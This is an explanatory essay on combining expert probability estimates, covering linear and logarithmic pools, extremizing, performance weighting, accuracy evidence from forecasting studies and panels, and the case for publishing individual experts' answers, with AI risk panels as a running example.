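Many risk figures are used to compare costs. If a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 2%. The choice between the linear and logarithmic pools matters only if their results fall on opposite sides of that threshold. For two equally weighted experts, Tammet and colleagues prove that the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and simple multiplication of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%. Decisions about rare disasters have much lower thresholds, where the rules often disagree. For the three experts who gave 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the safeguard is worth buying at the linear pool's 3.7% but not at the logarithmic pool's 1.03%.

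The argument for letting an alarmed expert dominate starts with two experts who put the probability at 10% and 0.1%. If exactly one is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected loss is the average of $100 million and $1 million, or $50.5 million. The linear pool gives this figure, and the safeguard is clearly worth buying. The logarithmic pool gives a probability of 1.04% and an expected loss of about $10 million.

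If the calmer expert's estimate falls to one in a billion, the linear pool's expected loss stays at about $50 million, but the logarithmic pool's falls to about $10,500. Even if the possible loss were $1 trillion, the logarithmic pool would give an expected loss of $10.5 million, which would not justify a $20 million safeguard. It is hard to believe that anyone should decline the safeguard when an expert with half the weight thinks there is a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion.

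However, the alarmed expert may be mistaken. In a panel of ten, one expert who misreads the question and answers 50% adds five percentage points to the linear pool, enough to justify the safeguard even if the other nine think the chance is negligible. A larger panel dilutes each mistake but is more likely to contain one. False alarms also cost money that could pay for protection against other risks.

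The assumption that exactly one expert is right also fits some panels badly. An expert who has read the others' reasons may already have lowered their estimate to allow for the chance that the others are right. If all the experts have done this, their answers are no longer rival theories, and treating them as rivals gives the most alarming theory too much weight.

The linear pool seems the better choice for an expected loss when the high estimate comes from a specific mechanism that the other experts have not ruled out, as with Panelist C's cracking pipes. If nobody can say what the high estimate is based on, the analyst should go back to the expert before letting that one answer determine a budget.

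The linear pool can give a lower risk than the logarithmic pool, so caution is not a good reason to choose it. If two experts say 50% and 99.9%, the linear pool gives 75% and the logarithmic pool gives 97%. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* calls the linear pool more conservative only because one expert's zero cannot force the pooled probability of a value to zero. Caution belongs in the decision threshold, where readers can see it. As Tammet and colleagues point out, the correct probability gives the lowest expected cost at every threshold, so a decision-maker has no reason to distort it when the stakes are high.

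### The case for the logarithmic pool as a default

Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes/no question, as the default way to combine probabilities. They cite its accuracy in forecasting studies, which the next section examines, and its consistency when new evidence arrives. They also argue that the linear pool wastes information from experts who give very low probabilities.

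Suppose an outsider who knows little about a subject gives an event a 10% probability, and an insider gives it 0.1%. If the insider instead said 0.01%, which suggests much stronger evidence, the linear pool would stay at about 5%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%.

The example is persuasive partly because we know the insider is better informed. An analyst who knew that would give the insider more weight under either rule. Without that knowledge, the analyst has to judge whether an extreme probability usually reflects strong evidence. Supporters of the logarithmic pool argue that careful forecasters almost never give one in a billion without a very good reason. That may be true of people who forecast regularly and see their scores, but scientists often calculate a tiny probability from a model and report it without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

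Critics have also produced cases in which the geometric mean gives poor answers, including the safeguard example above and risks that continue for many years. Suppose one expert thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% a year and another thinks it is 0.1% a year. Over 50 years, the first estimate implies a 99.5% chance of catastrophe and the second implies 4.9%.

| | Pool the yearly chances, then extend to 50 years | Extend each expert's chance to 50 years, then pool |
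|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 92.5% | 52.2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 40.8% | 75.9% |

If one of the two experts is right and we cannot tell which, the correct answer is 52.2%. The linear pool of the yearly chances is far too high because it keeps the risk at 5.05% a year, even though each quiet year should make us trust the second expert more. The example therefore counts against pooling too early as much as against the geometric mean. It also shows that the logarithmic pool can give a higher or lower figure than the linear pool, depending only on the period the analyst chooses.

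A card puzzle shows that no formula can be right for every panel. The dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each reports a 50% chance that the third player will win. A player holding the king would have reported 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win, yet every average of the two reports is 50%. Finding the correct answer requires knowing how the experts arrived at their numbers.

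After examples like these, some people on both sides of the debate settled on a compromise: they would use the linear pool when the experts rely on rival assumptions, only one of which can be right, and the logarithmic pool when each expert has already taken everything into account. The first half matches the case in which Tammet and colleagues show that the average is exact. The second half has less support. It fits Dietrich and List's recommendation for groups that share their information, but they base that recommendation on consistency, not on a proof that the resulting probability is correct.

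### Matching the rule to the use

Dietrich and List conclude that no single approach suits every case. In their view, the linear pool is justifiable as a fair procedure but not as a way of tracking the truth. Tammet and colleagues, however, give a case in which the average is exactly the true probability. The two positions are compatible because Dietrich and List consider experts whose evidence bears on the same case, while Tammet and colleagues' result concerns reports about alternative cases. An AI risk panel can contain both kinds of disagreement.

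In principle, an analyst could avoid choosing a formula by treating the experts' answers as evidence and updating on them with Bayes' rule. The analyst would need the probability of every possible set of answers given each possible state of the world. Dietrich and List doubt that anyone could supply these probabilities or that a group could agree on them. That doubt seems well founded for AI risks, because there is little record of how experts' answers relate to what later happened.

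What the analyst can do is ask each expert a few extra questions during the elicitation:

- Which evidence did you rely on, and have the other experts seen it?
- Does your estimate already allow for the chance that the others are right?
- Does your estimate depend on an assumption that another expert rejects?

Suppose a panel includes government staff who have read only published test results and company employees who have seen unpublished ones. If the employees can share those results, the panel should see them and answer again. If they cannot, the analyst should recognize that the employees' answers may reflect separate evidence and be wary of both linear and logarithmic pooling. If the experts still disagree because they hold rival theories, the linear pool is the natural choice for an expected loss, and the analyst should calculate the expected loss from each expert's answers before averaging.

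The analyst can then compare both pools with the decision threshold. With the $20 million safeguard, pools of 3% and 5% lead to the same decision, so there is no need to argue further about the formula. If the pools are 1% and 4%, the decision depends on whether the most alarmed expert has a good reason, and the remaining time and money are better spent investigating that reason than defending either average.

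## Choosing a rule by its record of accuracy, and setting weights

Researchers have compared the accuracy of pooling rules on hundreds of yes/no questions and hundreds of quantities whose answers are now known. On yes/no questions, the geometric mean of the odds usually beats the plain average of the probabilities by a small margin. The results for quantities conflict. Hardly any of the questions concerned rare disasters.

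### Yes/no questions

The main evidence for the logarithmic pool as a default is a 2014 paper by Satopää and colleagues, who pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of the odds had a lower quadratic penalty than the average probability or the median. In a 1978 experiment by Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and the average and the geometric mean performed about equally well. The individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two rules give nearly the same result.

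A later comparison used 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Half the questions had 78 or more forecasters. The table gives average penalties (lower is better), first with equal weights and then with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Method | Quadratic, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Quadratic, recent weighted more | Logarithmic, recent weighted more |
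|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability (linear pool) | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds (logarithmic pool) | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| The same, with the odds raised to the power 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The logarithmic pool scores better than the linear pool in all four columns. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily improves every method, and it improves the linear pool more than switching to the logarithmic pool would.

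Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities without rescaling did slightly better than the logarithmic pool. Skipping the rescaling pulls every answer towards zero, which offsets Metaculus users' tendency to overestimate the chance that the events they are asked about will happen. A rule can therefore do better because it corrects one group's bias, and a panel of AI experts may not share that bias.

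The comparison also used only probabilities from 1% to 99%. It contains no information about how the rules perform when experts say 0.1%.

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared a wider range of methods. Most had very similar accuracy, and most beat both the simple average and the median.

### Pushing the pooled figure towards 0 or 1

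Some analysts raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which moves the probability away from 50%. They call this extremizing. A power of 1.5 changes a pooled 20% to 11%, and a power of 2.5 changes it to 3%.

There are two common reasons for making an average forecast more extreme. Forecasters tend to squeeze their probabilities towards the middle, and each usually holds only part of the available evidence, so the average of their probabilities is also too close to the middle. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasts by language models, traces these reasons to a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues.

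In Satopää and colleagues' data, the extremized geometric mean of the odds had the lowest quadratic penalty of all the methods, but they chose the extremizing power after seeing the outcomes. On Metaculus, a power of 2.5 gave a worse logarithmic penalty than no extremizing, while a power of 1.5 did best on a set of recent questions.

The best power depends on how underconfident the forecasters are, which changes over time. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterwards. A fairer test picks the power that worked best on the previous 100 questions and applies it to the next one. Over about 200 questions, this method did roughly as well as the median and the plain geometric mean of the odds.

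Underconfidence may also explain part of the logarithmic pool's lead, because the logarithmic pool usually gives a more extreme answer than the linear pool. In one check, when both pools were extremized, each with its own best power, the logarithmic pool still had the lower logarithmic penalty, but the quadratic penalties were the same. In that check too, the powers were chosen on the same questions used for scoring.

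Extremizing is dangerous for rare risks. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5 turns a pooled probability of 1% into 0.1%, and a power of 2.5 turns it into 0.001%. Extremizing can also move the probability in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, two unrelated tests each raised a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw to 10%. The correct combined answer was 55%, but squaring the pooled odds gives 1.2%. Separate evidence should move a probability away from where the experts started, whereas extremizing moves it away from 50%. These directions match only when the starting probability is near 50%, or when the evidence moves the probability away from both the starting point and 50%.

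### Pooling forecasts by language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so they allow larger tests than human panels do. Peng and colleagues used ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public datasets. They compared 70 model forecasters in 16 groups, with more than 1,000 shared questions per group, and tested whether two weaker models, when combined, could match the strongest model in their group.

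They fitted a separate coefficient for each model on one set of questions and scored the result on another. With a linear pool, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups, and at least one pair came within 5% of the strongest model's quadratic penalty in all 16. Adding more models did not consistently help. There were 1,121 such pairs, about 70 per group, so finding one good pair is an easier test than showing that a typical pair does well.

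Peng and colleagues also fitted coefficients to the models' log odds. The coefficients need not sum to one, and when they sum to more than one, the result is an extremized logarithmic pool. This method can estimate the extremizing power from data if there are hundreds of resolved questions.

In Peng and colleagues' summary, two other 2026 studies suggest that a model's accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much it improves a pool. Aitchison and colleagues found that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated, so a weaker model with different errors may improve a pool more than another leading model would. Douven found that fitted combinations of fifteen models beat both the individual models and the classical pooling rules.

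In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran one model five times on each of 400 ForecastBench questions. Averaging more runs improved accuracy, and averaging the log odds did slightly better than averaging the probabilities. This resembles asking one expert the same question five times, since the runs share a model and its training. Murphy's system limits submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, so this test too leaves out very small probabilities.

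### Quantities

For quantities, the main comparison is between the linear pool and quantile averaging. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* tested both on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

Cooke reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 49 studies on subjects such as volcanoes, disease and air safety. Besides answering each study's main questions, the experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for test questions from their own field whose answers were known or would soon be known. The studies included 530 experts and 580 test questions in total.

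Cooke's main measure is statistical accuracy. If a set of percentiles is right, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The analyst compares these shares with the observed ones and calculates a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the percentiles are right. With 10 test questions and Cooke's formula:

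- One true answer outside the 90% range, with four below the median inside it and five above, gives a p-value of 0.68.
- Four outside, two at each end, gives 0.10.
- Six outside, three at each end, gives 0.002.

The test is lenient, because an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value four times in ten can still pass at the 5% level. The second measure, informativeness, is higher when the ranges are narrower, and doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.

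| Result across 49 studies | Linear pool, equal weights | Linear pool, performance weights | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average statistical accuracy | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Average informativeness | 0.49 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Studies where the test rejects it at the 5% level | 2 | 3 | 28 |
| Studies where the test rejects it at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Quantile averaging fails the lenient test in more than half of the studies. In one panel of six experts with 20 test questions, the p-value was 0.88 for the equally weighted linear pool and 0.0000000002 for the quantile average.

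Quantile averaging also gave worse single estimates than the linear pool. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared the average of the experts' medians with the median of the linear pool on the same test questions. The average of the medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth. They call this a 46% improvement for the linear pool, though using the linear pool's median reduces the error by about 32%.

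For example, they asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The linear pool's median was close to the correct answer, 200, but a few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533.

Cooke averaged the raw values, so these results do not cover averaging on the log scale, which the NRC used for pipe breaks. Neither Cooke's 49 studies nor the economic comparison scored the logarithmic pool, so the evidence for it comes almost entirely from yes/no questions.

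For larger panels, Hora and colleagues suggested in 2013 taking the median of the experts' cumulative curves. With an odd number of experts, the median of the probabilities at each value and the median of the values at each percentile give the same curve, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. But the median ignores how far an extreme expert's estimate is from the others, which readers of a risk report may need to know.

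### Why the results for quantities conflict

The two tests used different kinds of panel. Economists forecasting next year's inflation see the same published data, and their ranges usually overlap. On such a panel, quantile averaging can remove some of the linear pool's excess width. Cooke's panels include many experts whose ranges do not overlap. Cooke and colleagues describe one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Quantile averaging gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

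Statistical accuracy gives no credit for narrow ranges, whereas the usual scoring rules combine accuracy and narrowness in one number, so sharpness can make up for poor calibration. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) illustrates this with two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days. Both assign each of the same ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, to 100 days.

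The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 45 of the 100 days given a 45% chance. For the second forecaster, it rains on only 1 of the 100 days given 45% and on 99 of the 100 days given 55%. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, but they separate wet days from dry ones almost perfectly and get the better quadratic score (0.18 against 0.34, on a scale where 2 is worst).

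Nane and Cooke also scored several ways of combining the experts' judgments in the 49 panels on statistical accuracy, informativeness and the distance of the median from the truth. Using only the expert in each panel whose medians were closest to the truth gave the smallest errors and the highest informativeness. But that expert's typical statistical accuracy was 0.02, compared with 0.29 for the equally weighted linear pool. An analyst would also need to know the true values to pick that expert.

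According to *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, averaging probabilities can be better in one part of a distribution and averaging quantiles in another, for example one in the tail and the other in the centre. A method can therefore score better over the whole distribution but do worse in the part that matters for a risk report.

AI risk panels look more like Cooke's panels than like a survey of economists, because their members often differ by factors of ten or more and the tail matters most. Cooke's evidence is therefore a good reason not to average their raw quantiles.

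### Weights from test questions

The simplest choice is to give every expert the same weight, as NRC did in its mixture distribution. Cooke's alternative, called the Classical Model, sets the weights from the test questions. Cooke's *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016) gives the formula:

weight = statistical accuracy × informativeness, or zero if the accuracy is below a cut-off

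The analyst picks the cut-off whose pool scores best on the test questions, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose three experts have the p-values calculated above, 0.68, 0.10 and 0.002, and informativeness scores of 1, 1.5 and 2. Without a cut-off, their weights are about 82%, about 18% and less than 0.5%. The third expert has almost no influence despite giving the narrowest ranges, because p-values vary by factors of hundreds and informativeness varies much less.

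The performance-weighted pool does very well in the table of 49 studies, but Cooke chose its weights using the same questions that were used to score it. Cooke and colleagues therefore cross-validated the comparison by setting the weights on 80% of each study's test questions and scoring the pools on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins would be about two in ten million.

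The score in that comparison is the product of accuracy and informativeness, the same product that sets the weights. On the held-out questions, performance weighting had lower average accuracy than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54) but scored higher because its ranges were narrower. Someone who worries mainly about missing a severe outcome might prefer equal weights.

The weights are also unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 test questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these 560 cases, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

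Other researchers, including Wilson and Winkler, have asked whether an expert's performance lasts or merely reflects luck and fatigue on the day. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each test question among the panel's members, 1,000 times per study, which removes any lasting difference between experts. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the differences could still be noise in about a fifth of the panels.

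This is good evidence that some experts are better than others at stating ranges, but weaker evidence about who to trust on a particular question. Nane and Cooke analyzed the ice-sheet study and found that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within the experts' ranges, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. The choice of test questions can therefore matter a great deal.

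An AI risk panel could answer test questions about next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of reported incidents. The answers would show which experts give ranges that are far too narrow, but not whether those experts can judge the chance of a catastrophe. A report that gave one person nearly all the weight because of ten benchmark questions would be hard to defend. Equal weights are the safer baseline for such a panel, with performance weights as a second calculation.

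### What a weight does in each pool

The same weights have different effects in the two pools. The table shows this for the three experts who gave an incident a 10%, 1% and 0.1% chance.

| Weights on the 10%, 1% and 0.1% answers | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 3.70% | 1.03% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 6.22% | 2.61% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 2.26% | 0.41% |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.55% | 0.32% |

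The linear pool depends mainly on the weight given to the highest estimate. Dropping that expert cuts the linear pool to about a seventh of its value and the logarithmic pool to about a third. Moving the 0.1% expert's weight to the 1% expert raises the linear pool only from 3.7% to 4.0%, but roughly doubles the logarithmic pool, from 1.03% to 2.2%. The weight on the highest estimate therefore needs the most careful justification in a linear pool, while every weight matters in a logarithmic pool.

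Cooke designed performance weights for the linear pool, multiplying each expert's statistical accuracy by their informativeness. In a logarithmic pool of full distributions, an expert with a narrow range already has more influence than their weight suggests, and multiplying by informativeness would increase that influence further. An analyst who wants performance weights in a logarithmic pool should probably base them on statistical accuracy alone.

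### Telling a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast

Suppose one expert gives every event on a list of independent events a 1% chance, and another gives every event 0.1%. One of them is right. How many events must resolve before we can tell which expert it is?

If the 1% expert is right, the chance that none of 299 events happens is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%, so seeing none would be strong evidence against 1%. But if the 0.1% expert is right, there is still a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 happens, so seeing one event is not enough to conclude that the 1% expert is right.

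We need 628 questions to keep the chance of error at 5% or less in both directions. The expert who forecasts 1% expects about six events, and the expert who forecasts 0.1% expects fewer than one, so we choose the 1% forecast if three or more events happen. This rule is wrong 5% of the time if the true probability is 1%, and 2.6% of the time if it is 0.1%.

The expected quadratic penalty is almost the same for forecasts of 0.1% and 1%. If the true probability is 1%, the expert who says 0.1% has an expected penalty only 0.009², or about 0.00008, higher per question than the expert who says 1%. On Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the gap between the linear and logarithmic pools was 0.006, over 70 times as large. Average scores on ordinary questions therefore provide almost no evidence about which rule is better at small probabilities.

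No comparable set of 628 resolved questions exists for AI catastrophe. No catastrophe of the kind these panels consider has happened, and a question about whether one will happen in a given year resolves only once a year, so collecting 628 answers would take more than six centuries. Asking about many countries or companies does not solve this, because a single failure could affect all of them and the answers would not be independent. AI systems also change within months, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2025 is weak evidence about the risk in 2030. After the worst outcomes, there might be nobody left to score the forecasts.

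Nuclear engineers have a longer record but face the same difficulty. The 638 years of boiling-water reactor operation would be just enough to distinguish a rate of 1% a year from 0.1%, but the NRC's competing means for large breaks were 0.026% and 0.0006% a year, which are too low for that record to distinguish.

Experts can still build a record on the earlier steps of a risk model, such as whether a new AI system will pass a certain hacking test by December. These questions resolve often and have moderate probabilities, so a few dozen outcomes can show which experts are badly overconfident, and a few hundred can show which pooling rule works better for that panel. Using that rule for the final step, where the experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 1%, assumes that they make the same kinds of error about events that nobody has seen.

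## Publishing each expert's judgment beside the pooled result

An author cannot use past accuracy to decide which pool to trust when the experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 1%, so some readers will reasonably prefer a rule that the author did not use. They can apply it only if they have each expert's answers, because different panels can produce the same pooled result. In the earlier example, two panels with opposite patterns of agreement both pool to 50%, and two different panels can also produce the same pooled curve.

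### Two panels with the same pooled curve

Suppose six experts estimate how much AI-enabled fraud will cost a country next year. They all think the loss depends on whether banks adopt a new identity check. If banks adopt it, the loss has a median of $1 million and a 95th percentile of $10 million. If they don't, the median is $100 million and the 95th percentile is $1 billion. Both distributions are lognormal.

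On the undecided panel, every expert gives a 50% chance that the banks will adopt the check. On the divided panel, three experts are sure the banks will adopt it and three are sure they won't.

| | Undecided panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' medians | $10 million (all six) | $1 million (three), $100 million (three) |
| Experts' means | $135 million (all six) | $2.7 million (three), $266 million (three) |
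| Linear pool: median, mean, 95th percentile | $10 million, $135 million, $600 million | $10 million, $135 million, $600 million |
| Logarithmic pool: median, mean | $10 million, $135 million | $10 million, $27 million |

The two linear pools are identical because each is an equal mixture of the low and high curves. The undecided panel is not divided into camps, but a reader who sees the two peaks in a plot of its pool might think it is.

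The logarithmic pools differ, so publishing both the linear and logarithmic pools reveals that the divided panel disagrees, but the gap between them does not show what kind of disagreement it is. If five experts agreed and a sixth gave a median 54 times higher, all with the same error factor, the linear mean would also be five times the logarithmic mean.

The two panels should also proceed differently, because the undecided one would learn most from the banks and the divided one from comparing its members' reasons.

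### What readers can do with the individual answers

If a report publishes each expert's answer, readers can recompute the pooled result without one expert or a whole camp. The divided panel's linear mean falls from $135 million to $2.7 million without the high camp and rises to $266 million without the low camp. Brothers mentions "Olympic" scoring, which discards the highest and lowest answers to limit the influence of outliers. It doesn't help with the divided panel, where it removes one expert from each camp and leaves the mean at $135 million.

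The individual answers also show how much the pooled result depends on the choice of experts. If the organiser had recruited four experts from the high camp and two from the low one, the linear pool's median would be about $39 million. With two from the high camp and four from the low, it would be about $2.5 million. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, concluded that the mix of experts had almost certainly affected the outcome. In 1994 the economist Nordhaus asked experts about the damage from climate change and found a systematic divide between natural and social scientists, so a pooled figure from such a panel depends heavily on how many of each the organiser invited.

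Individual answers can also reveal misunderstandings, such as the earlier confusion between the average loss and the loss from a single attack. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* warns that medical experts may make the same kind of mistake. A reader who sees all the ranges can ask why one is much wider than the rest.

### What earlier studies released

In 1995 Morgan and Keith published *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts*, and the US government's Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) later redrew some of its plots in a report on scientific uncertainty. In these plots, each of 16 numbered experts has a row showing eight numbers. A line covers the expert's full range, tick marks enclose the 95% interval, a box covers the middle half of the probability, and two dots mark the best estimate and the mean.

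In one plot, all but one of the experts broadly agree on climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. In another, they differ widely on the temperature difference between the equator and the poles, including whether it would grow or shrink. Notes such as "with state change" mark a few rows as answers given under a different assumption. A pooled curve would have to leave those answers out or mix them with the rest.

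Later climate studies kept the format. In 2001, Morgan and colleagues asked forest experts how doubling carbon dioxide would change the carbon stored in trees and soil. In several cases the experts disagreed about whether the stored carbon would rise or fall. Some gave separate answers for North America and Eurasia, or for soils with and without permafrost.

In 2006 Morgan and colleagues published the judgments of 24 experts on how much airborne particles offset warming. CCSP compared them with the range in the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Even after CCSP widened the IPCC's range by adding two of its intervals together, 13 of the 24 experts had lower limits below it and 7 had upper limits above it. CCSP concluded that the IPCC's range may have been overconfident. It needed each expert's limits to make these counts, and a pooled curve doesn't show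 them.

Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 climate scientists for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*. All 14 ranked the effect of clouds as the largest source of their own uncertainty about future temperature.

According to CCSP, researchers usually tell the experts in these interviews that their names will be published but not linked to their answers.

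The NRC did something similar for its pipe-break panel, listing the panelists by name and their answers by letter. The appendices give the panelists' qualifications, the minutes of their meetings, the questions, each member's general approach and the detailed results. A reader can therefore trace the high boiling-water mean to Panelist C and find C's reason for it.

Earthquake hazard studies assign responsibility differently. In the method that Budnitz and colleagues developed in the 1990s, as CCSP describes it, the experts first evaluate a range of viewpoints, which outside proponents may defend in person. Each expert then advises on how to represent the position of the whole scientific community. A technical facilitator interviews the experts one by one, leads the group discussions and combines everything into one full distribution for the site. The facilitator and the experts jointly "own"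 the study and defend it. The process takes weeks or more of the experts' time.

Each expert in such a study tries to represent the views of the whole community, whereas each of Morgan and Keith's rows shows one expert's own opinion. Because the experts have already allowed for one another's views, their answers will lie closer together than their own opinions do. An author who publishes individual answers should state whether the experts gave their own opinions or tried to represent the community's.

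The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has released individual answers the longest. The survey began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990, according to the bank's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page. Anyone can download the mean, the median, a measure of the spread and every economist's forecasts. The bank's *Individual Forecasts* page has a single file of these forecasts since the last quarter of 1968, with 62 pages of documentation.

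Each economist has a confidential number, which stays the same for every variable they forecast. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the bank lists recent contributors' names and employers in each published survey, but never beside their numbers, and it makes no exceptions.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers* describes flaws in these numbers. In the early surveys, some forecasters seem to disappear for years and then return, which suggests that the organisers gave one number to two people. The bank cannot check because it has no paper records from that time. Anyone who runs a repeated panel should therefore keep a secure, confidential list that matches codes to people.

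Researchers on expert judgment have also published individual experts' assessments from their own studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the assessments from studies up to 2006 became public in 2008 and were still online when they wrote. Cooke (2007) wants analysts to treat expert judgments as scientific data, and scientists normally expect to see the data behind an average. The test of quantile averaging on 49 panels could not have been run if those panels had kept only their pooled results.

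### When not to combine at all

Some researchers think that an analyst should often publish the individual distributions and no pooled result. CCSP recommends this when the experts' distributions hardly overlap, for example because the experts belong to rival schools of thought, and cites Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments* (1996) and a 1990 textbook by Morgan and Henrion. CCSP argues that a panel is not a random sample. The errors in ten measurements of a table tend to cancel, so the average is better than most of the single measurements. But when ten experts are split between two theories, one theory may be wrong and the apparent outlier may be right, so the share of experts who believe a theory is a poor guide to the chance that it is true.

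CCSP advises running the whole analysis separately for each school of thought. For the divided panel, a safeguard that prevented half of the fraud would save an average of $1.3 million on the low camp's figures and $133 million on the high camp's.

- If the safeguard costs $1 million, both camps' figures justify buying it.
- If it costs $200 million, neither camp's figures do.
- If it costs $20 million, only the high camp's figures do.

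A pooled figure could matter only in the third case, where the decision depends on which camp is right. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, gives similar advice. It treats large differences between experts as possibly useful because they may reveal different schools of thought, though they may also reflect some experts' systematic optimism or pessimism.

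Someone following this advice still has to decide whether to buy the $20 million safeguard. Buying it makes sense on average for anyone who thinks the high camp has more than a 14% chance of being right, so either choice implies a view about the weights. Publishing the 14% threshold seems more useful than publishing either pool, because the decision-maker can then consider whether the chance that the banks will not adopt the check is above 14%, instead of how to average the experts.

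Separate analyses also become unwieldy when the experts do not fall into clear schools of thought. If twelve experts have medians spread evenly between $1 million and $100 million, the analyst must either produce twelve results or sort the experts into groups they would not recognise.

Other climate researchers reject Keith and Morgan's advice against routinely combining expert judgments. According to Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, Bamber and Aspinall's 2013 study of ice sheets and sea-level rise relied on performance-weighted combinations of the experts' judgments, and in 2016 it was one of ten papers chosen to highlight five years of research in *Nature Climate Change*.

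Brothers mentions a philosophical version of the dispute in a footnote. Morris argued in 1986 that only individuals have beliefs, so a group's probability may mean nothing. Shafer replied that one person can be as divided as a group. The undecided expert in the fraud example fits Shafer's reply, since that expert's distribution is the same as the divided panel's linear pool.

Whichever side is right, the author needs the individual answers, because analysing the schools separately and calculating performance weights both require them.

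### Objections to publishing individual answers

Experts may be less candid if they expect their answers to be published under their names. Someone who believes a risk is 30% when colleagues say 1% might report 5% to avoid looking foolish. The usual remedy is to publish the answers under codes instead. CCSP explains that this reduces peer pressure, especially when experts estimate extreme values, and Burgman (2026), in *Risk and expert judgment*, recommends anonymous judgments as protection against groupthink.

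Complete secrecy would also make it easier for experts to slant their numbers. CCSP points out that even when results are nominally anonymous, experts know their peers may ask them to defend their answers, which discourages slanting. This claim is based on its authors' experience interviewing experts, not on an experiment. Publishing written reasons beside each expert's code keeps some of this deterrent, because colleagues can criticize the reasoning without knowing whose it is.

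Replacing names with codes does little to hide experts' identities on a small panel, though. NRC had twelve panelists, and its appendices contain base-case calculations under the names of four people. A reader could compare these with the lettered answers, or look for a panelist's known opinions in the description of each member's approach. Using one code for all of an expert's answers increases the risk, because a reader who recognises one answer can identify the rest. But without a common code, readers cannot multiply each expert's own probabilities through a chain of steps and then pool the results.

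Withholding the individual answers does not fully protect the experts. When three equally weighted experts say 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the linear pool is 3.7%. If the experts who said 10% and 1% share their answers with each other, they can work out the third: 3 × 3.7% − 10% − 1% = 0.1%. On a panel of two, each expert can work out the other's answer without any sharing.

The analyst can lower the risk of identifying an expert by leaving job titles and fields off the rows, rewriting the reasons in neutral language, and showing each expert their own entry before publication. If a panel is still too small to hide anyone, it seems better to withhold the names than the answers. Readers need the answers to recalculate anything, and they can learn most of what the names would add from a short summary of the panel's backgrounds. The experts should agree to these terms before the interviews begin.

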